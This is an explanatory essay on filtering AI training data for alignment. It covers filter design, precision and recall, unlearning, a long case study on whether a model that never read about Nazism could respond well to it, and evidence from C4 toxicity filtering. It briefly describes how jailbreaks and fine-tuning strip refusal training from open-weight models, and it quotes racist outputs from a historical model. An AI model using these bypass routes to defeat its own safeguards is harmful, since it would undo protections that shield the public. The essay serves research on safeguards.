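# Filtering Training Data to Align AI Models: What It Achieves and What a Model Loses by Not Knowing

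## What filtering training data means and why developers do it

A language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It learns to do this from a very large body of writing, much of it from the web, and the contents of that writing largely determine what the model can do and how it tends to behave. Data filtering means removing chosen documents, passages or words from the training data before the model learns from them. Developers routinely filter out spam and duplicates. Filtering for alignment (the effort to make a model behave as its developers intend, including in situations they did not foresee) removes harmful text, such as racist abuse or instructions for growing a dangerous virus, even if it is well written. A standing objection is that a model that has not been trained on harmful ideas may handle them badly when a user brings them up.

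### Where a model's knowledge and habits come from

Training begins with pretraining, the longest stage. Developers split the training text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and feed the model a stretch of them. The model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the token that actually follows slightly more probable. If *p* is the probability the model gave to that token, training reduces the average of −log *p* over all the text.

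A model learns both facts and manners through this procedure. It gets better at completing "The capital of Peru is" once its weights encode the answer, and better at predicting how a quarrel on a web forum continues once it can produce the next insult. Here, knowledge means specific facts or methods that a model can learn only from text containing them or the information needed to work them out. A propensity is a tendency to behave in some way, such as being insulting, that doesn't depend on precise facts.

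Pretraining uses enormous amounts of text. The AI company Reflection pretrained its model Beam on 23.8 trillion tokens, according to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Given a question, it may answer or add five more questions, because many web pages list questions one after another.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, and Beam's safety training is a fairly typical example. Reflection gave a model the company's written safety policy and a request, and collected several candidate answers. A second model, the judge, discarded candidates that helped with harmful requests or refused harmless ones. Another model rewrote the reasoning in the remaining answers so it didn't read like a recital of the policy, and Reflection trained on the results without the policy in the prompt. Reflection then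 used reinforcement learning, in which a judge scores the model's answers and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. In Reflection's tests, the finished Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and answers 81.5% of harmless ones.

None of this removes what the model learned in pretraining. Refusal training, the part of post-training that uses examples of declining, teaches a model when to withhold an answer, but the facts behind the answer can stay in the weights, where anyone who gets past the refusal can reach them. One way to do that is a jailbreak, a prompt worded so that the model fails to refuse. Another is fine-tuning, which trains the model further on a small new set of data. If the new examples show an assistant answering every request, the model becomes less likely to refuse. This can take little data because the model already knows the subject. *If It's Nice,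 Do It Twice* (Young, 2026) cites earlier experiments showing that even harmless fine-tuning can accidentally weaken safety training.

The problem is worst for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. A company that serves a model through its own website can watch the traffic and block requests, but once the weights are public, users can fine-tune the model on their own machines and remove any separate safety software. The AI Security Institute, a UK government research body, observes in *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) that people can often undo post-training protections with few resources.

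### How a filter works

Before filtering training data, developers must decide what the model should not learn. This is hard because an unwanted ability is usually closely related to a wanted one. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) uses the term "capability shaping" for reducing undesired abilities without harming desired ones. For example, a model should be able to help with biology research but not with making a biological weapon.

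O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) published how they built their filter in *Deep Ignorance*, so it is a good example to follow through the remaining steps. They wanted to filter out knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon. Their labelled examples included about 20,000 scientific papers that the makers of an existing test had marked as containing such knowledge, or a safer stand-in for it, and about 60,000 papers on general biology. They also added artificial examples written by a language model.

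They then had to screen more than 400 million documents, far too many to run through a large model with a reasonable amount of computation. The blog post that accompanies *Deep Ignorance*, a paper from EleutherAI, a nonprofit group that trains and studies open models, describes two stages of filtering. The first used little computation and checked documents against a blocklist of roughly 6,000 terms that seldom occur outside the target subject. Around 90% of documents contained fewer than two of the terms and went straight into the training data. The rest got a more careful check from a classifier, a small model that the team had trained on the labelled examples to tell target documents from harmless ones. The whole pipeline added less than 1% to the computation used for training.

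A classifier produces a score, so someone has to choose a threshold. In Young's notation, the filter keeps document *d* if Score(*M*, *d*, φ) < τ, where *M* is the scoring model, φ is the written standard of what is acceptable and τ is the threshold. A lower τ removes more of the targeted text but also more harmless text. Every threshold involves this tradeoff, though a better classifier makes it less severe.

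Removing documents shrinks the training set, and if most of them are about one subject, the model may be weak in that whole area. Developers can fill the gap with other text, preferably harmless text from a neighbouring field, and then train the model from the beginning. To measure the filter's effect, researchers train another model on the unfiltered data and keep everything else the same, as O'Brien and colleagues did with models of 6.9 billion weights.

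### Precision, recall and an invented example

Precision and recall measure how well a filter sorts text. Precision is the share of removed text that needed removing, and recall is the share of text that needed removing that the filter removed.

In an invented example, a developer has 1,000,000 documents and wants to remove the 1%, or 10,000, that cover a certain topic. The filter catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 2% of the others.

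| Invented example | Removed | Kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| On target | 9,500 | 500 | 10,000 |
| Harmless | 19,800 | 970,200 | 990,000 |
| All documents | 29,300 | 970,700 | 1,000,000 |

The filter's recall is 95%. Its precision is 9,500 / 29,300, or about 32%, so about two of every three documents it flagged were harmless. Precision is low because target documents are rare. The filter wrongly flags only 2% of harmless documents, but there are so many of them that these errors outnumber the target documents it catches. If 10% of the documents were on target, the same filter would reach a precision of about 84%.

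Whether 32% is bad depends on what the developer loses. The corpus shrinks by under 3%, and if the wrongly flagged documents are a random sample, losing them will hardly affect the model. But they usually aren't random. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that filters for hate speech can flag legitimate writing in African American English. The loss then falls on one group of speakers. Similarly, most of the documents wrongly flagged by a filter for weapons-related biology will be about other areas of biology.

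The 500 target documents that slip through are about 1 in 1,900 of the filtered corpus, down from 1 in 100 before filtering. That reduction may be enough if the aim is to make a model less rude, but it may not help if one of the 500 is a complete set of instructions. Young proposes filtering again, using a model trained on the cleaner corpus as the new classifier. If the first pass catches 80% of harmful text and the second catches half of what remains, the two remove 90%. Nobody had tested the idea when Young proposed it, and the second classifier may well miss the same documents as the first.

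Some losses would remain even with a perfect classifier, because some documents are both harmful and useful. Call the harmful documents *H*, the useful ones *U*, and those that are both *B*. If a filter removes a share *S* of *H* without regard to usefulness, it also removes, on average, *S* × |*B*| / |*U*| of the useful text. Young presents this as an upper limit on the loss, but it is an average, since a filter that removed the documents in *B* first would lose more. The formula also leaves out harmless documents flagged by mistake. Suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 target documents in the invented example are also valuable to honest researchers. A 95% filter removes about 1,900 of them, and all of these count as correct removals when precision is calculated. *B* is probably close to empty for racist rhetoric or gore, so filtering them removes little useful text, but filtering chemistry and biology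 removes more.

### The case for filtering

The argument for filtering is that a model that never learned how to make a bomb needs no training to withhold the instructions, and a jailbreak that defeats its refusals gets the attacker very little. EleutherAI makes roughly this case, contrasting filtering with refusal training, which restricts access to knowledge the model still has.

According to *Position* (2026), a paper about how alignment methods could serve censors, a model cannot produce information that was absent from pretraining unless later training or the prompt supplies it. This slightly overstates the limit, because a model can sometimes combine things it did learn. Young gives the example of a chemistry textbook, a hardware catalogue and a logistics tutorial, each of which would pass any review, but which together might enable something dangerous. Someone who has the missing documents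 can also restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the model or pasting them into the prompt. Filtering still makes the knowledge harder to get out than post-training does, and AISI reports that undoing filtering often takes significantly more computing. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which grew out of a meeting of more than 100 researchers and officials, calls filtering "currently the safeguard hardest to strip out after release".

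A major drawback of filtering is that developers have to do it before pretraining. A developer who later finds that the filter missed something must either pay the full cost of training the model again or rely on other safeguards.

Developers filter training data with different aims, and evidence for one does not carry over to the others. The most familiar aim is to make output less offensive by removing slurs, hate speech and pornography, which is an attempt to change how a model tends to behave. Another is to reduce a model's dangerous knowledge by removing particular facts and methods, mostly about weapons. A more ambitious aim is to improve a model's dispositions by removing text from which it might pick up a general readiness to deceive people or go along with harmful requests, including stories and essays about AI systems that behave badly. One reason to expect different results is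 that a laboratory method may appear in a few thousand documents, most of which a filter can plausibly find, while rudeness is all over the web and a model needs only a little of it to learn it. EleutherAI lists as a question for discussion why filtering seems to work for dangerous biology but not for toxic language.

The same procedure can also remove material that isn't harmful. A government could use the same blocklist and classifier to remove accounts of a massacre it would like people to forget. *Position* presents the cost as some reassurance, since only well-resourced organisations can retrain a large model from scratch, but governments are among those that could pay for it.

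### Filtering compared with unlearning

Unlearning is an attempt to get the same result after training. The developer trains a finished model further so that it loses a chosen body of knowledge. This takes far less compute than pretraining again, and it can deal with a danger that nobody noticed before pretraining.

Many unlearning methods mask the knowledge they target without removing it, according to *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025), which cites experiments by Deeb and Roger. To test for this, researchers can take a model that has apparently forgotten a set of facts, fine-tune it on some of them, and ask about the rest. If the model then answers correctly, the fine-tuning cannot have taught it those remaining facts, so they must have been in the weights all along. Unlearning is also difficult because a capability is hard to define, hard to trace to particular training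 documents, and hard to remove without damaging something else. Filtering shares the first of these difficulties, but it does not require finding anything inside the model, because the developer works on documents that a person can read and check. The Singapore Consensus lists reliable unlearning among the things that researchers still need to develop.

### What developers report

Filtering is now common practice, at least in name. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a review published by the research centre GovAI in August 2026, covers five current safeguards: pretraining data filtering, post-training, monitoring of use, control over who gets access, and evaluations before release. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) call filtering one of the most common safeguards for open-weight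 language models. According to AISI, some developers have cited filtering to justify releasing their weights.

Developers publish little detail about how they filter for safety. In 2025 EleutherAI complained that some companies reported doing it, but that none described the method, the amount of text removed or the effect on the model. Reflection's report on Beam, from November 2026, gives little more. Its safety chapter is about forty pages long but has only one short paragraph on filtering, with no quantities, thresholds or error rates. Reflection removed duplicates so that the model would memorise less, took out sexual and other "not safe for work" content, and scrubbed personal data. It promises detection tailored to individual harms in future, which suggests that Beam's filter had no separate stage for weapons. Reports on the most capable models can be just as brief. In OpenAI's *GPT-6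 Astra System Card* (2026), the section on the model's data and training takes up less than two pages, while the section on monitoring the model takes up more than 25.

EleutherAI's explanation is that companies have the computing power to study pretraining but don't want to help competitors or invite copyright lawsuits by describing their data, while academic and nonprofit researchers have rarely been able to afford the experiments. Falling hardware prices have begun to make the experiments more affordable.

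## Would a model that had never read about Nazism respond well to it?

Jeff Wu, whose job included work on fine-tuning, set out the objection to filtering in a May 2021 blog post, *Filtering vs finetuning*. Companies had started selling access to language models pretrained on uncurated web text, and with certain prompts those models could insult people, spread disinformation or encourage suicide. Wu compared two remedies, using racism as the example. A developer can filter racist documents out of the training data, or keep them, let the model gain knowledge in pretraining, and use fine-tuning to teach it how to behave. For instance, the developer could train the model to argue against a racist thesis when a user asks for an essay supporting one.

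Wu accepts that filtering is easier than fine-tuning. Fine-tuning needs good examples, which people probably have to help make, and someone has to decide how the model should behave. A developer who filters faces similar decisions but can avoid many of them by being very conservative about what to keep. Wu objects that removing bad text avoids the real question of what the model should do instead. The filtered data may contain very few examples of the behaviour the developer wants, and people may disagree about what that behaviour should be.

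Users can also still ask a filtered model for racist text. If someone requests an essay on an overtly racist thesis, the essay's quality depends on how well the model generalises from other essays and from statements resembling the thesis. Wu draws "a very imperfect analogy" with raising a child to be anti-racist, and says parents should teach children about racism and how to combat it rather than shelter them from it.

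Wu also expected filtering to work less well as models improved, because a better model would infer the intent behind a racist essay even if it had seen nothing similar in pretraining. Wu expected fine-tuning to work better, because a better model would need fewer examples to learn the values its developers wanted to teach. Wu had no strong opinion about what developers should do in 2021, but agreed that their pretraining data needed improvement.

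A filtered model might still write the racist essay, or it might know too little about racism to respond well. These worries are in tension, because a model that can reconstruct racist reasoning from other material can probably also recognise that reasoning when a user supplies it. If Wu is right about generalisation, filtering will protect less as models improve, but it will also leave them less naive. However, a model can't recover a historical event by generalising, as it can an argument. Nazism is a useful test case because responding well to it requires both knowing the history and recognising the reasoning.

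### What a good answer about Nazism requires

Suppose a developer has removed everything about Nazism from an otherwise modern training set. A user asks the model for a short speech in praise of a political movement. The user says it took power in a defeated and humiliated country in the 1930s, put millions of unemployed people back to work, built motorways, gave factory workers cheap holidays and restored national pride. All of these claims have some basis in fact. An ordinary model would identify the movement at once, but the filtered model would have only the user's account and would probably write the speech.

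Such a model would most obviously fail to recognise references to Nazism. Even the full name might not help, since a model that knew only the ordinary meanings of its two words could take "National Socialism" for a kind of left-wing politics. Codes are harder to recognise. Neo-Nazis write "88" for "Heil Hitler" because H is the eighth letter of the alphabet, and even a very intelligent reader could not reliably work out the slogan from the number. It is easier to recognise the kind of movement from a description. If the user adds that it blamed a minority for the country's defeat and wanted that minority out of public life, a model that has read about other persecutions can recognise the resemblance without knowing the name.

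A model needs facts to know what Nazism led to, and the flattering description contains none of the relevant ones. The regime murdered about six million Jews, killed Roma, disabled people and many others, and started a war in which tens of millions died. A model might suspect that a movement like this turned violent, but that suspicion wouldn't answer a pupil who asks what happened. The filtered model also couldn't correct the user's claims, for example by pointing out that rearmament created many of the jobs, or that the official unemployment figures left out many people whom the regime had driven from work.

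The model's judgement holds up better, provided the user is honest. If the request mentions that the movement stripped a minority of citizenship, the model needs only ordinary moral knowledge to object. If the request leaves this out, a model with good values may still praise the movement, because it is correctly judging a misleading description. Researchers who tested a filtered model only on honest descriptions of Nazi policy would therefore miss the problem.

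A good answer also has to suit the person asking. "Why did so many people support Hitler?" could come from a pupil, a historian or a sympathiser. The pupil needs a plain account. The historian may want the party's appeal to farmers set out in its own terms, without a condemnation in every paragraph. The sympathiser may ask next about the motorways built under Hitler, or raise an innocent-sounding doubt about the number of deaths, which is a common way into Holocaust denial. A filtered model could still simplify its language for a child, but it would lack the facts to give a useful answer. It would struggle more with the sympathiser, because it would never have seen how these conversations usually go.

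A pupil who asks this model an honest question about Nazism may be worse off than anyone else, because the model will either not answer or make something up. A sympathiser who hides the movement's name gets a speech about jobs and motorways, which is unpleasant but could be about many governments.

### Removing propaganda, the whole subject or hateful text

Wu's argument is about removing racist documents, but the child in the analogy never hears about racism at all. Parents can keep *Mein Kampf* off the shelf and still teach their child about Nazism by giving them Anne Frank's diary. The objection is therefore stronger against a developer who filters out everything about racism than against one who filters out only racist documents.

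A propaganda filter removes what Nazis and their admirers wrote to win people over, such as speeches, party newspapers and neo-Nazi websites. It keeps histories, memoirs, trial records and encyclopaedia articles, so the model still learns what Nazism was and what it did, mostly from people who opposed or studied it. The model may get worse at recognising new slang that circulates only among neo-Nazis, or at helping a historian reproduce the style of a 1930s pamphlet. An inaccurate classifier could also discard a history of the Nazi press because it quotes so much of it. But if the filter works as intended, the model still learns nearly everything the pupil needs.

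A subject filter removes all discussion of Nazism, including condemnation. The objection to filtering is strongest here, because the filter removes Nazi ideas together with the text that would teach the model to recognise and answer them. It also removes material on other subjects. Raphael Lemkin coined the word "genocide" in a 1944 book about occupied Europe, and a filter that discards whole documents would remove that book, much of the later writing on international law, and accounts of the Rwandan genocide that compare it to the Holocaust. Meanwhile, much nineteenth-century antisemitism would survive because it never mentions Hitler. The model would have read some of the ideas that Nazism drew on, but much less about what they led to.

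A perfect subject filter is hard to build. Kocur (2026), in *Wieszcz-XIX*, describes the related problem of keeping later text out of a collection of Polish writing from 1800 to 1918. His blocklist included "hitler" and "gestapo", but he had to leave out "stalin", which turned up as a surname in the press of 1914, and the Polish words for tank and airfield, which were already in use by 1918. A blocklist also can't catch a modern book with no modern vocabulary. After training, he found that at least 90 later texts had got through from one of his two sources, including eleven volumes of Proust in a translation from the late 1930s. A subject filter for Nazism would similarly miss a memoir that refers only to "the occupation" or "the camps".

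A model trained on filtered data might still piece together a rough idea of Nazism from passing mentions that the filter left in. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* cites GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that picked up some basic French from scraps of French in its English training documents. A model that learned about Nazism this way would know more than the objection assumes, though it would still understand the history poorly.

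A hate filter removes abusive text about any group, whoever wrote it. It takes out most Nazi propaganda and leaves most history, so the model still learns the main facts. But the model also sees less contempt of every kind, so it may be slower to notice when a user directs contempt at a new target. Hate filters can also discard survivors' testimony that quotes the slurs people shouted at them. The hate filter is the familiar kind of filter for offensive language, and it is closest to the case Wu had in mind. The subject filter is more of a thought experiment, though a badly set propaganda filter could have nearly the same effect.

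### Can the model make up for what it has not read?

One reply to the objection is that the model can generalise, because a modern corpus without Nazism still covers slavery, the Armenian genocide, apartheid and many arguments about why persecution is wrong. This reply is convincing for a request that openly describes persecution, but much weaker for the flattering speech, where the user has left out everything that resembles those other cases. A cautious model might notice that it had heard only one side and ask what became of the movement's opponents, which would be a good response and requires no knowledge of Nazism. But the model would become tiresome if it treated every request for a speech about jobs and motorways that way, and it still couldn't tell anyone what happened.

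The model's response also depends on the filter. A filter that removes only material about Nazism leaves many other persecutions in the data for the model to learn from, while a broad hate filter leaves fewer examples of the language that went with all of them. Nazism also influenced some of what people now call general moral knowledge, because post-war writers on human rights had it in mind. Removing the subject would leave plenty of moral argument in the data, but some of it would lack its best-known example.

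Another reply is that the model can look up what it wasn't taught. The developer can put a short account of Nazism in the prompt or give the model a search tool, and O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could use facts supplied in context. This works well when the user names the movement. It also works for "88" if the model runs a search, since reference sites explain the code. It works less well for the flattering description, because the model has to detect a problem before it can choose what to search for. A developer could have the model search on every political question, though this would be slower and more expensive. Even then, a user could paste in a pamphlet that denies the Holocaust, and a model with no background knowledge would have to judge whether the pamphlet or the search results looked more reliable. And if the weights are public, whoever runs the model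 decides whether it has a search tool.

The developer could also remove Nazism from the pretraining data and teach the model about it in post-training, with a few carefully chosen histories and some examples of good answers. This plan is reasonable, but it gives up the idea that the model should never read about Nazism. It also brings back the work that Wu said filtering avoids, because someone has to write those answers and decide what a good one looks like. If the examples are few, the model may learn little more than to condemn Nazism when it sees the word "Nazi", which would pass a simple safety test but wouldn't help the pupil or the historian.

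The experimental evidence on this reply is mixed. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* cites studies in which filtering out toxic text made it harder to train models to handle toxic requests. However, the paper's own models, trained on data with medical content filtered out, learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered model did. This result is encouraging for a developer who only wants refusals, which require little more than recognizing a question's topic, but refusing every question about Nazism would be a failure.

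### What would count as evidence

A direct test would need several models built from the same modern text and given the same post-training. One would train on all of the text, one on everything except Nazi propaganda, and one on everything except material about Nazism, with other text replacing what was removed. Researchers would ask each model about Nazism by name, by euphemism and in code, and give it descriptions of Nazism that either mention the persecution or leave it out. They would also vary what users reveal about themselves. Graders would need to score recognition, factual knowledge, judgement and suitability separately, because an overall score could hide a total failure in one of them.

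The objection would be weaker if the model trained without the subject responded to the flattering description about as well as the unfiltered one, for instance by asking what the user had left out. If it objected to every open description of persecution but wrote the speech whenever the user hid the persecution, the objection would still hold, but only as a claim that the model lacks facts, not that it lacks values. A poor showing by the model that had lost only propaganda should worry developers most, since that filter is much closer to what they might use. Repeating the test with larger models would check Wu's forecast. If it is right, gaps in recognition and judgement should shrink as models generalise better, while the gap in historical facts should not.

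Ordinary models can't easily stand in for a model that has never read about Nazism. Researchers could invent a movement that no model has read about, but an ordinary model would notice its resemblance to Nazism. Telling a model to pretend it has never heard of Hitler doesn't work either. *History LLMs*, by Göttlich, Loibner and Voth, argues that no prompt can fully remove a model's knowledge of later events. It compares such a model to a historian of the 1938 Munich Agreement, who can't forget the Second World War and the Holocaust. Their solution is to train models from scratch on text published before a chosen date.

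### Models trained only on old text

Several of these models now exist. Göttlich and colleagues built Ranke-4B, a family of models with four billion weights each and cutoff dates from 1913 to 1946. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion weights and was trained on books and other documents from 1700 to 1913. The largest in mid-2026 was talkie. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) report that it has 13 billion weights and that they trained it on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, a date they chose because of American copyright law.

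In *The Archive is Not a Toy* (2026), Polay, Farr and Jack, doctoral students in history and computer science, mention a Reddit thread in which people repeatedly prompted talkie to predict Hitler's rise, but they don't report its answers. In any case, talkie is a poor test of whether a model can recognise Nazism without having read about it. The Nazi party dates from 1920 and became the second largest in the German parliament in September 1930, so English-language newspapers in talkie's training period had covered it. Its training data shouldn't cover the dictatorship, the war or the Holocaust. A model whose training data stops in 1913 is a better test because it predates the party entirely.

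Talkie's documented answers on race are ugly. When Polay and colleagues asked whether it would let a Black professor teach its child, it answered no and added that "Black and white should be kept separate." In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) had talkie and GPT-5.5, a modern OpenAI model, complete twelve sentences on contested moral questions, including contraception, the death penalty and women in high political office. The two models took opposite sides on ten of them. Talkie called interracial marriage unsuccessful, on the ground that "differences of race are hostile to harmony in marriage".

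This doesn't prove that a model without the lessons of Nazism ends up racist, because talkie has read a large amount of racist text and very little of what people later wrote against it. A filtered modern model would have read decades of anti-racist writing, with only one subject missing. The difficulty is clearest with Kocur's Polish models, which had read almost nothing published after 1918 and produce antisemitic statements because the newspapers and books of the time contained them. These models support the point that a subject filter would leave older antisemitism in the data, but they can't show how a model would treat that antisemitism after also reading the modern case against it.

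These models don't give a fair picture of their own period either. Polay and colleagues point out that talkie learned only from digitised English print, probably written mostly by white, male and elite authors. Yakura and colleagues compared talkie's answers with the oldest opinion polls they could find, from 1936 onwards, and talkie matched the majority view on only five of eight questions. The ten disagreements with GPT-5.5 also need some care, because the researchers picked questions that people argue about and forced GPT-5.5 to take a side after it had avoided doing so in 94 of 300 attempts.

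Later knowledge can also leak into models trained on old text. Levine and colleagues found that talkie had learned some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany, despite a filter meant to remove documents from after 1930. Luo and colleagues tested several such models on 1,744 historical events and found that few later events had leaked. Even by a lenient standard, talkie showed knowledge of only 0.9% of the events after its cutoff. They traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks, one about the 1964 Civil Rights Act, to journals that a library had catalogued under the year of their first volume. They warn that later social values could leak in the same way and would be much harder to detect, because someone would have to elicit particular answers and judge them.

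Post-training can also introduce modern influences. To make talkie conversational, Levine and colleagues used one of Anthropic's Claude models to grade its answers and another to hold practice conversations with it, which they acknowledge inevitably gave it some modern habits. A condemnation of Nazism from talkie might therefore reflect Claude's influence, while praise might reflect the prejudices of the 1920s. Luo and colleagues avoided much of this modern influence by building TypewriterLM's practice answers almost entirely from words found in documents written before 1914.

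These models are also weak, so a bad answer may have nothing to do with the missing subject. When Luo and colleagues asked about events before each model's cutoff, the conversational version of talkie gave the right year and some correct detail for 34.5% of them. The best version of TypewriterLM did so for 6.2%. A model that can't reliably describe events covered by its training data isn't a good guide to how a capable model would respond with one gap in its knowledge.

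Ranke-4B offers a somewhat better comparison, because its versions differ mainly in their cutoff dates. Researchers could give the 1913 and 1946 versions the same flattering description of Nazism and see whether only the later one produces a critical response. But the later version would also have been trained on text about two world wars, the Depression and other events of those 33 years, so researchers couldn't attribute a difference to Nazism alone. Some of what people published about Hitler in the 1930s was also admiring, so the later version might not respond critically even though its training data covered Nazism.

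## Filtering offensive text and images from web data

Early filters for offensive text were often just lists of words. Google researchers built C4, a corpus of English web pages for training their T5 model, from an April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They discarded every page containing any word on the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words". The list was first made to stop a search engine from suggesting rude words, and it includes "sex" and "porn" as well as slurs. DeepMind instead filtered the data for its Gopher and Chinchilla models with SafeSearch, the explicit-content filter in Google's search engine, and some other companies trained classifiers.

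*What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) surveyed 55 technical reports, mostly on English language models. It found that interest in filtering surged around 2021, after which developers relied more on post-training to reduce harm and disclosed less about their filters. Much of the evidence on how these filters affect models therefore comes from experiments between 2021 and 2023, on models that are tiny by today's standards.

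### What the C4 word list removed

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared C4 with a version that had gone through every cleaning step except the word list. The list removed 30 million of 395 million pages, or less than 8%, but those pages held 42 billion of the 198 billion tokens, or about 21%. The removed pages were on average more than three times as long as those that stayed, presumably because a long page has more chances to contain a listed word.

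Dodge and colleagues grouped 100,000 of the removed pages into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the pages, were mainly sexual. Others covered science, medicine, law and politics. This suggests that the list removed many inoffensive pages, although a page about politics can also be abusive.

They also used a model trained on tweets to estimate each page's dialect. The list had removed 42% of the pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but 6.2% of those in white-aligned English. The estimates are rough because web pages don't read much like tweets, but the gap is very large. One likely cause is that the list includes a slur that Black speakers also use among themselves without hostility.

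Dodge and colleagues found that, of the identity terms they checked, words for sexual orientation were the most strongly associated with removal. They read a sample of removed pages and judged 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" to be inoffensive or not sexual. Most of these pages were therefore the kind the list was meant to remove, but it also removed discussions of same-sex marriage.

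### Less toxic output, slightly worse recognition

Dodge and colleagues studied the data but did not train models on it. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, trained 28 models with 1.5 billion weights each to test choices about pretraining data, including toxicity filters. They scored documents with Perspective, a classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit that estimates how likely a text is to be toxic, meaning profane, insulting, threatening or hostile to an identity group. They removed every document that scored above a threshold, and tested five thresholds from 0.95 down to 0.3. For comparison, they trained one model on text filtered with the C4 word list and another on text with the *least* toxic documents removed.

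They measured how readily a model produced toxic text by having it continue each prompt many times and scoring the continuations with Perspective. They also measured how well it recognised toxic text, by fine-tuning it on labelled examples and testing it on new ones. The results for C4 are shown below as changes relative to a model trained on all the text.

| Filter applied to C4 | Text kept | Toxic output | Recognising toxicity |
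|---|---|---|---|
| Remove scores above 0.9 | 94.9% | −9.0% | −0.9% |
| Remove scores above 0.7 | 85.8% | −23.8% | −1.6% |
| Remove scores above 0.5 | 75.8% | −35.0% | −1.8% |
| Remove scores above 0.3 | 60.8% | −52.1% | −5.2% |
| C4 word list | 78.6% | −25.6% | −1.8% |
| Remove the least toxic text | 92.2% | +15.6% | +1.4% |

With the strictest filter, the chance that at least one of 25 continuations of a harmless prompt was toxic fell from 41.8% to 19.8%. Filtering also made the model worse at recognising toxicity, as critics of filtering expect, but the loss was small until the filter became very strict. Most of the loss was on the hard cases in DynaHate, a collection of hateful and harmless posts that people wrote to fool classifiers. On a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect, the strictest filter lowered the model's score by about seven and nine points on the two DynaHate tests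 and by less than two points on each of the others.

The strict filters also shrank the corpus, which could have hurt the model by itself. Longpre and colleagues raise this possibility for general question answering, where the strictest filter lowered performance by 2.7%. The smaller corpus is a less convincing explanation for the loss of recognition, because recognition improved by 1.8% when they filtered C4 for writing quality instead and kept only 46% of the text. Toxic output also rose by about 10%. Toxic text can be well written, and books in their data scored high on both quality and toxicity.

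The experiment has other weaknesses. Longpre and colleagues could afford only one training run for each filter, so some of the smaller differences may be noise. They used Perspective both to select the documents to remove and to grade the models' output, which favours the Perspective filters over the word list. They also fine-tuned every model on thousands of labelled examples before the recognition test. A filtered model might do much worse without that fine-tuning. If so, a fairly ordinary amount of fine-tuning may make up for most of what the filter removed.

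Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, had earlier found a similar trade-off at DeepMind with models of 1.4 billion weights. Their strictest filter kept only 22% of C4's documents. On a measure that combines precision and recall, a toxicity classifier built on the internal activity of the model trained on those documents scored 0.73, against 0.78 for one built on the unfiltered model. They also tried leaving the data unfiltered and screening the model's output instead. They generated up to four continuations and chose one that a separate classifier rated as harmless, which worked better than any of their data filters. The unfiltered model with screening produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts for 31% of toxic prompts, compared with 41% for the model trained on the most strictly filtered data.

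Longpre and colleagues advise developers to prioritise recognising toxicity during pretraining and to reduce toxic output afterwards. Welbl and colleagues' result supports this for a developer who controls how people use the model. The advice is less useful for open-weight models, because users can switch the screening off. The table shows that a moderate filter does the model little harm, so the advice is stronger than the evidence for it. A later experiment, which added 4chan posts to clean text, tests the idea more directly.

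### Why filters remove history, law and ordinary speech

A filter for offensive text responds to words that are common in abuse, but people also need those words to describe abuse, study it, forbid it or talk about themselves. A sex education page, for example, shares much of its vocabulary with pornography. Stranisci and Hardmeier ran a list of hate-speech terms over sentences from Common Crawl that mention named people, and the five most frequent matches included "slave", "blacks" and even "married to". A list that flags "slave" will remove a lot of writing about slavery, most of which presumably doesn't defend it.

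Stanford HAI's *Borrowing from the Law to Filter Training Data for Foundation Models* (2022) describes a similar problem with court rulings. Peter Henderson, Mark Krass and colleagues tested common filters on a large collection of legal documents they had assembled, and found that toxicity filters could remove important portions of civil-rights rulings, including *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 decision against racial segregation in American public schools. The court had to describe segregation to rule against it, and it used the word "Negro", which was ordinary in 1954 but which a classifier trained on modern forum comments may treat as a sign of abuse. The filters were also inconsistent, sometimes removing toxic content from a short text but leaving it in a longer one.

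Unlike word lists, classifiers can take context into account, but they learn from human labels, which can be biased. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak et al., 2021) identifies two sources of bias. Annotators who don't know African American English often mistake it for abuse. Many abusive comments also target minorities, so words such as "gay" and "Muslim" appear in a large share of the toxic examples, and a classifier can learn to treat the words themselves as evidence of toxicity.

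Xu and colleagues detoxified GPT-2 without filtering its pretraining data. They either fine-tuned it on comments labelled as harmless or used a toxicity classifier to steer its output away from abuse. They then measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting a text. With one method, perplexity roughly doubled on harmless tweets in white-aligned English but rose by a factor of 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities. To compare dialects, they used pairs of tweets with the same meaning in African American English and white-aligned English, so subject matter can't explain the gap. At the most extreme setting of another method, perplexity on the African American English versions was almost 400 times as high as on the white-aligned versions, up from about three times before detoxification. A model in that state would be useless to everyone, so the milder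 settings are more informative.

Welbl and colleagues showed that filtering pretraining data has a similar effect. Their model trained on unfiltered data predicted Wikipedia sentences about male and female actors equally well. The model trained on filtered data did worse on both, with a larger drop for women. The drop was also larger for text about Hispanic Americans than for text about European Americans, and for tweets in African American English than for those in white-aligned English.

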